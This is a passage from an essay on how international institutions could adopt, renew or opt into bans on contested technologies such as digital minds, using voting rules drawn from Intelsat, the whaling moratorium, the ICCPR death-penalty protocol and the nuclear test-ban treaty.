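A supermajority rule would add a contested ban to the list if, say, two-thirds or three-quarters of voters supported it. This would protect the permissive side from narrow majorities without requiring the restrictive side to win unanimous support.

The rule can require more than one kind of majority. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founding members would have 15% together. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Adding a ban to a prohibition list could similarly require support from two-thirds of countries, together containing at least two-thirds of the world's population, so that neither a few large countries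 nor many small ones could impose it.

Thresholds could also change over time. According to Forethought, some important decisions in the early Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For certain decisions, the 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. For a contested ban, the delay could last years instead of days, which would give opponents time to make their case.

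If removing a ban takes the same high majority as adding one, the permissive side will find it hard to undo any ban that passes. The drafters could instead require renewal, so that a contested ban would expire unless, say, two-thirds voted every ten years to keep it. Under that rule, the whaling moratorium would have failed a renewal vote in 2006, when members split almost evenly. A global ban on defaming religions could have passed in 2007 but would have lapsed if it had come up for renewal in 2010.

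Renewal is much less attractive to people who fear irreversible acts. Even if a ban has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, its chance of surviving ten in a row is only about 35%. During a single lapse, someone could create a billion digital minds or send ships to another galaxy. For such acts, the drafters could require a ban to fail two votes, ten years apart, before it ends.

### Bans that people can opt into

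The least coercive arrangement is a ban that binds only those who accept it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, restricts the death penalty but does not abolish it. In 1989 the General Assembly voted 59 to 26, with 48 abstentions, to adopt an optional protocol for countries willing to abolish it. About 90 countries have joined. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United States have not, and they still execute people.

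Joining the protocol, which has no provision for withdrawal, can restrain a country's later governments. The Philippines joined in 2007, and ten years later its House of Representatives voted to bring back the death penalty for drug crimes. Opponents argued that this would break the protocol, and the bill stalled in the Senate.

A global enforcer could make such commitments much firmer. A community that rejected enhancement could ask it to enforce the ban within the community's own territory, even if future rulers changed their minds. Permissive communities elsewhere would lose nothing, but dissenters within the community and children born into it could lose out, so the arrangement would be hard to defend unless they were free to leave.

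An opt-in ban does not protect its members from being outgrown by non-members. Some communities that would give up a technology only if their rivals did too could sign a ban that takes effect once enough others have joined. For instance, a ban on digital minds might start when countries with 90% of the world's computing power had signed it. Such a ban might never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them have refused. Even so, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after 1998, so an agreement of this kind may influence behavior before it is binding.

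Members could also reward outsiders for complying. Under Forethought's draft treaty, countries that stopped training the most advanced AI models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share in its profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Restrictive communities could similarly refuse to trade with anyone who created digital minds, as long as the enforcer did not treat a boycott as extortion. But a boycott works only while its members have something that outsiders need, and they may have less to offer as permissive economies outgrow theirs.
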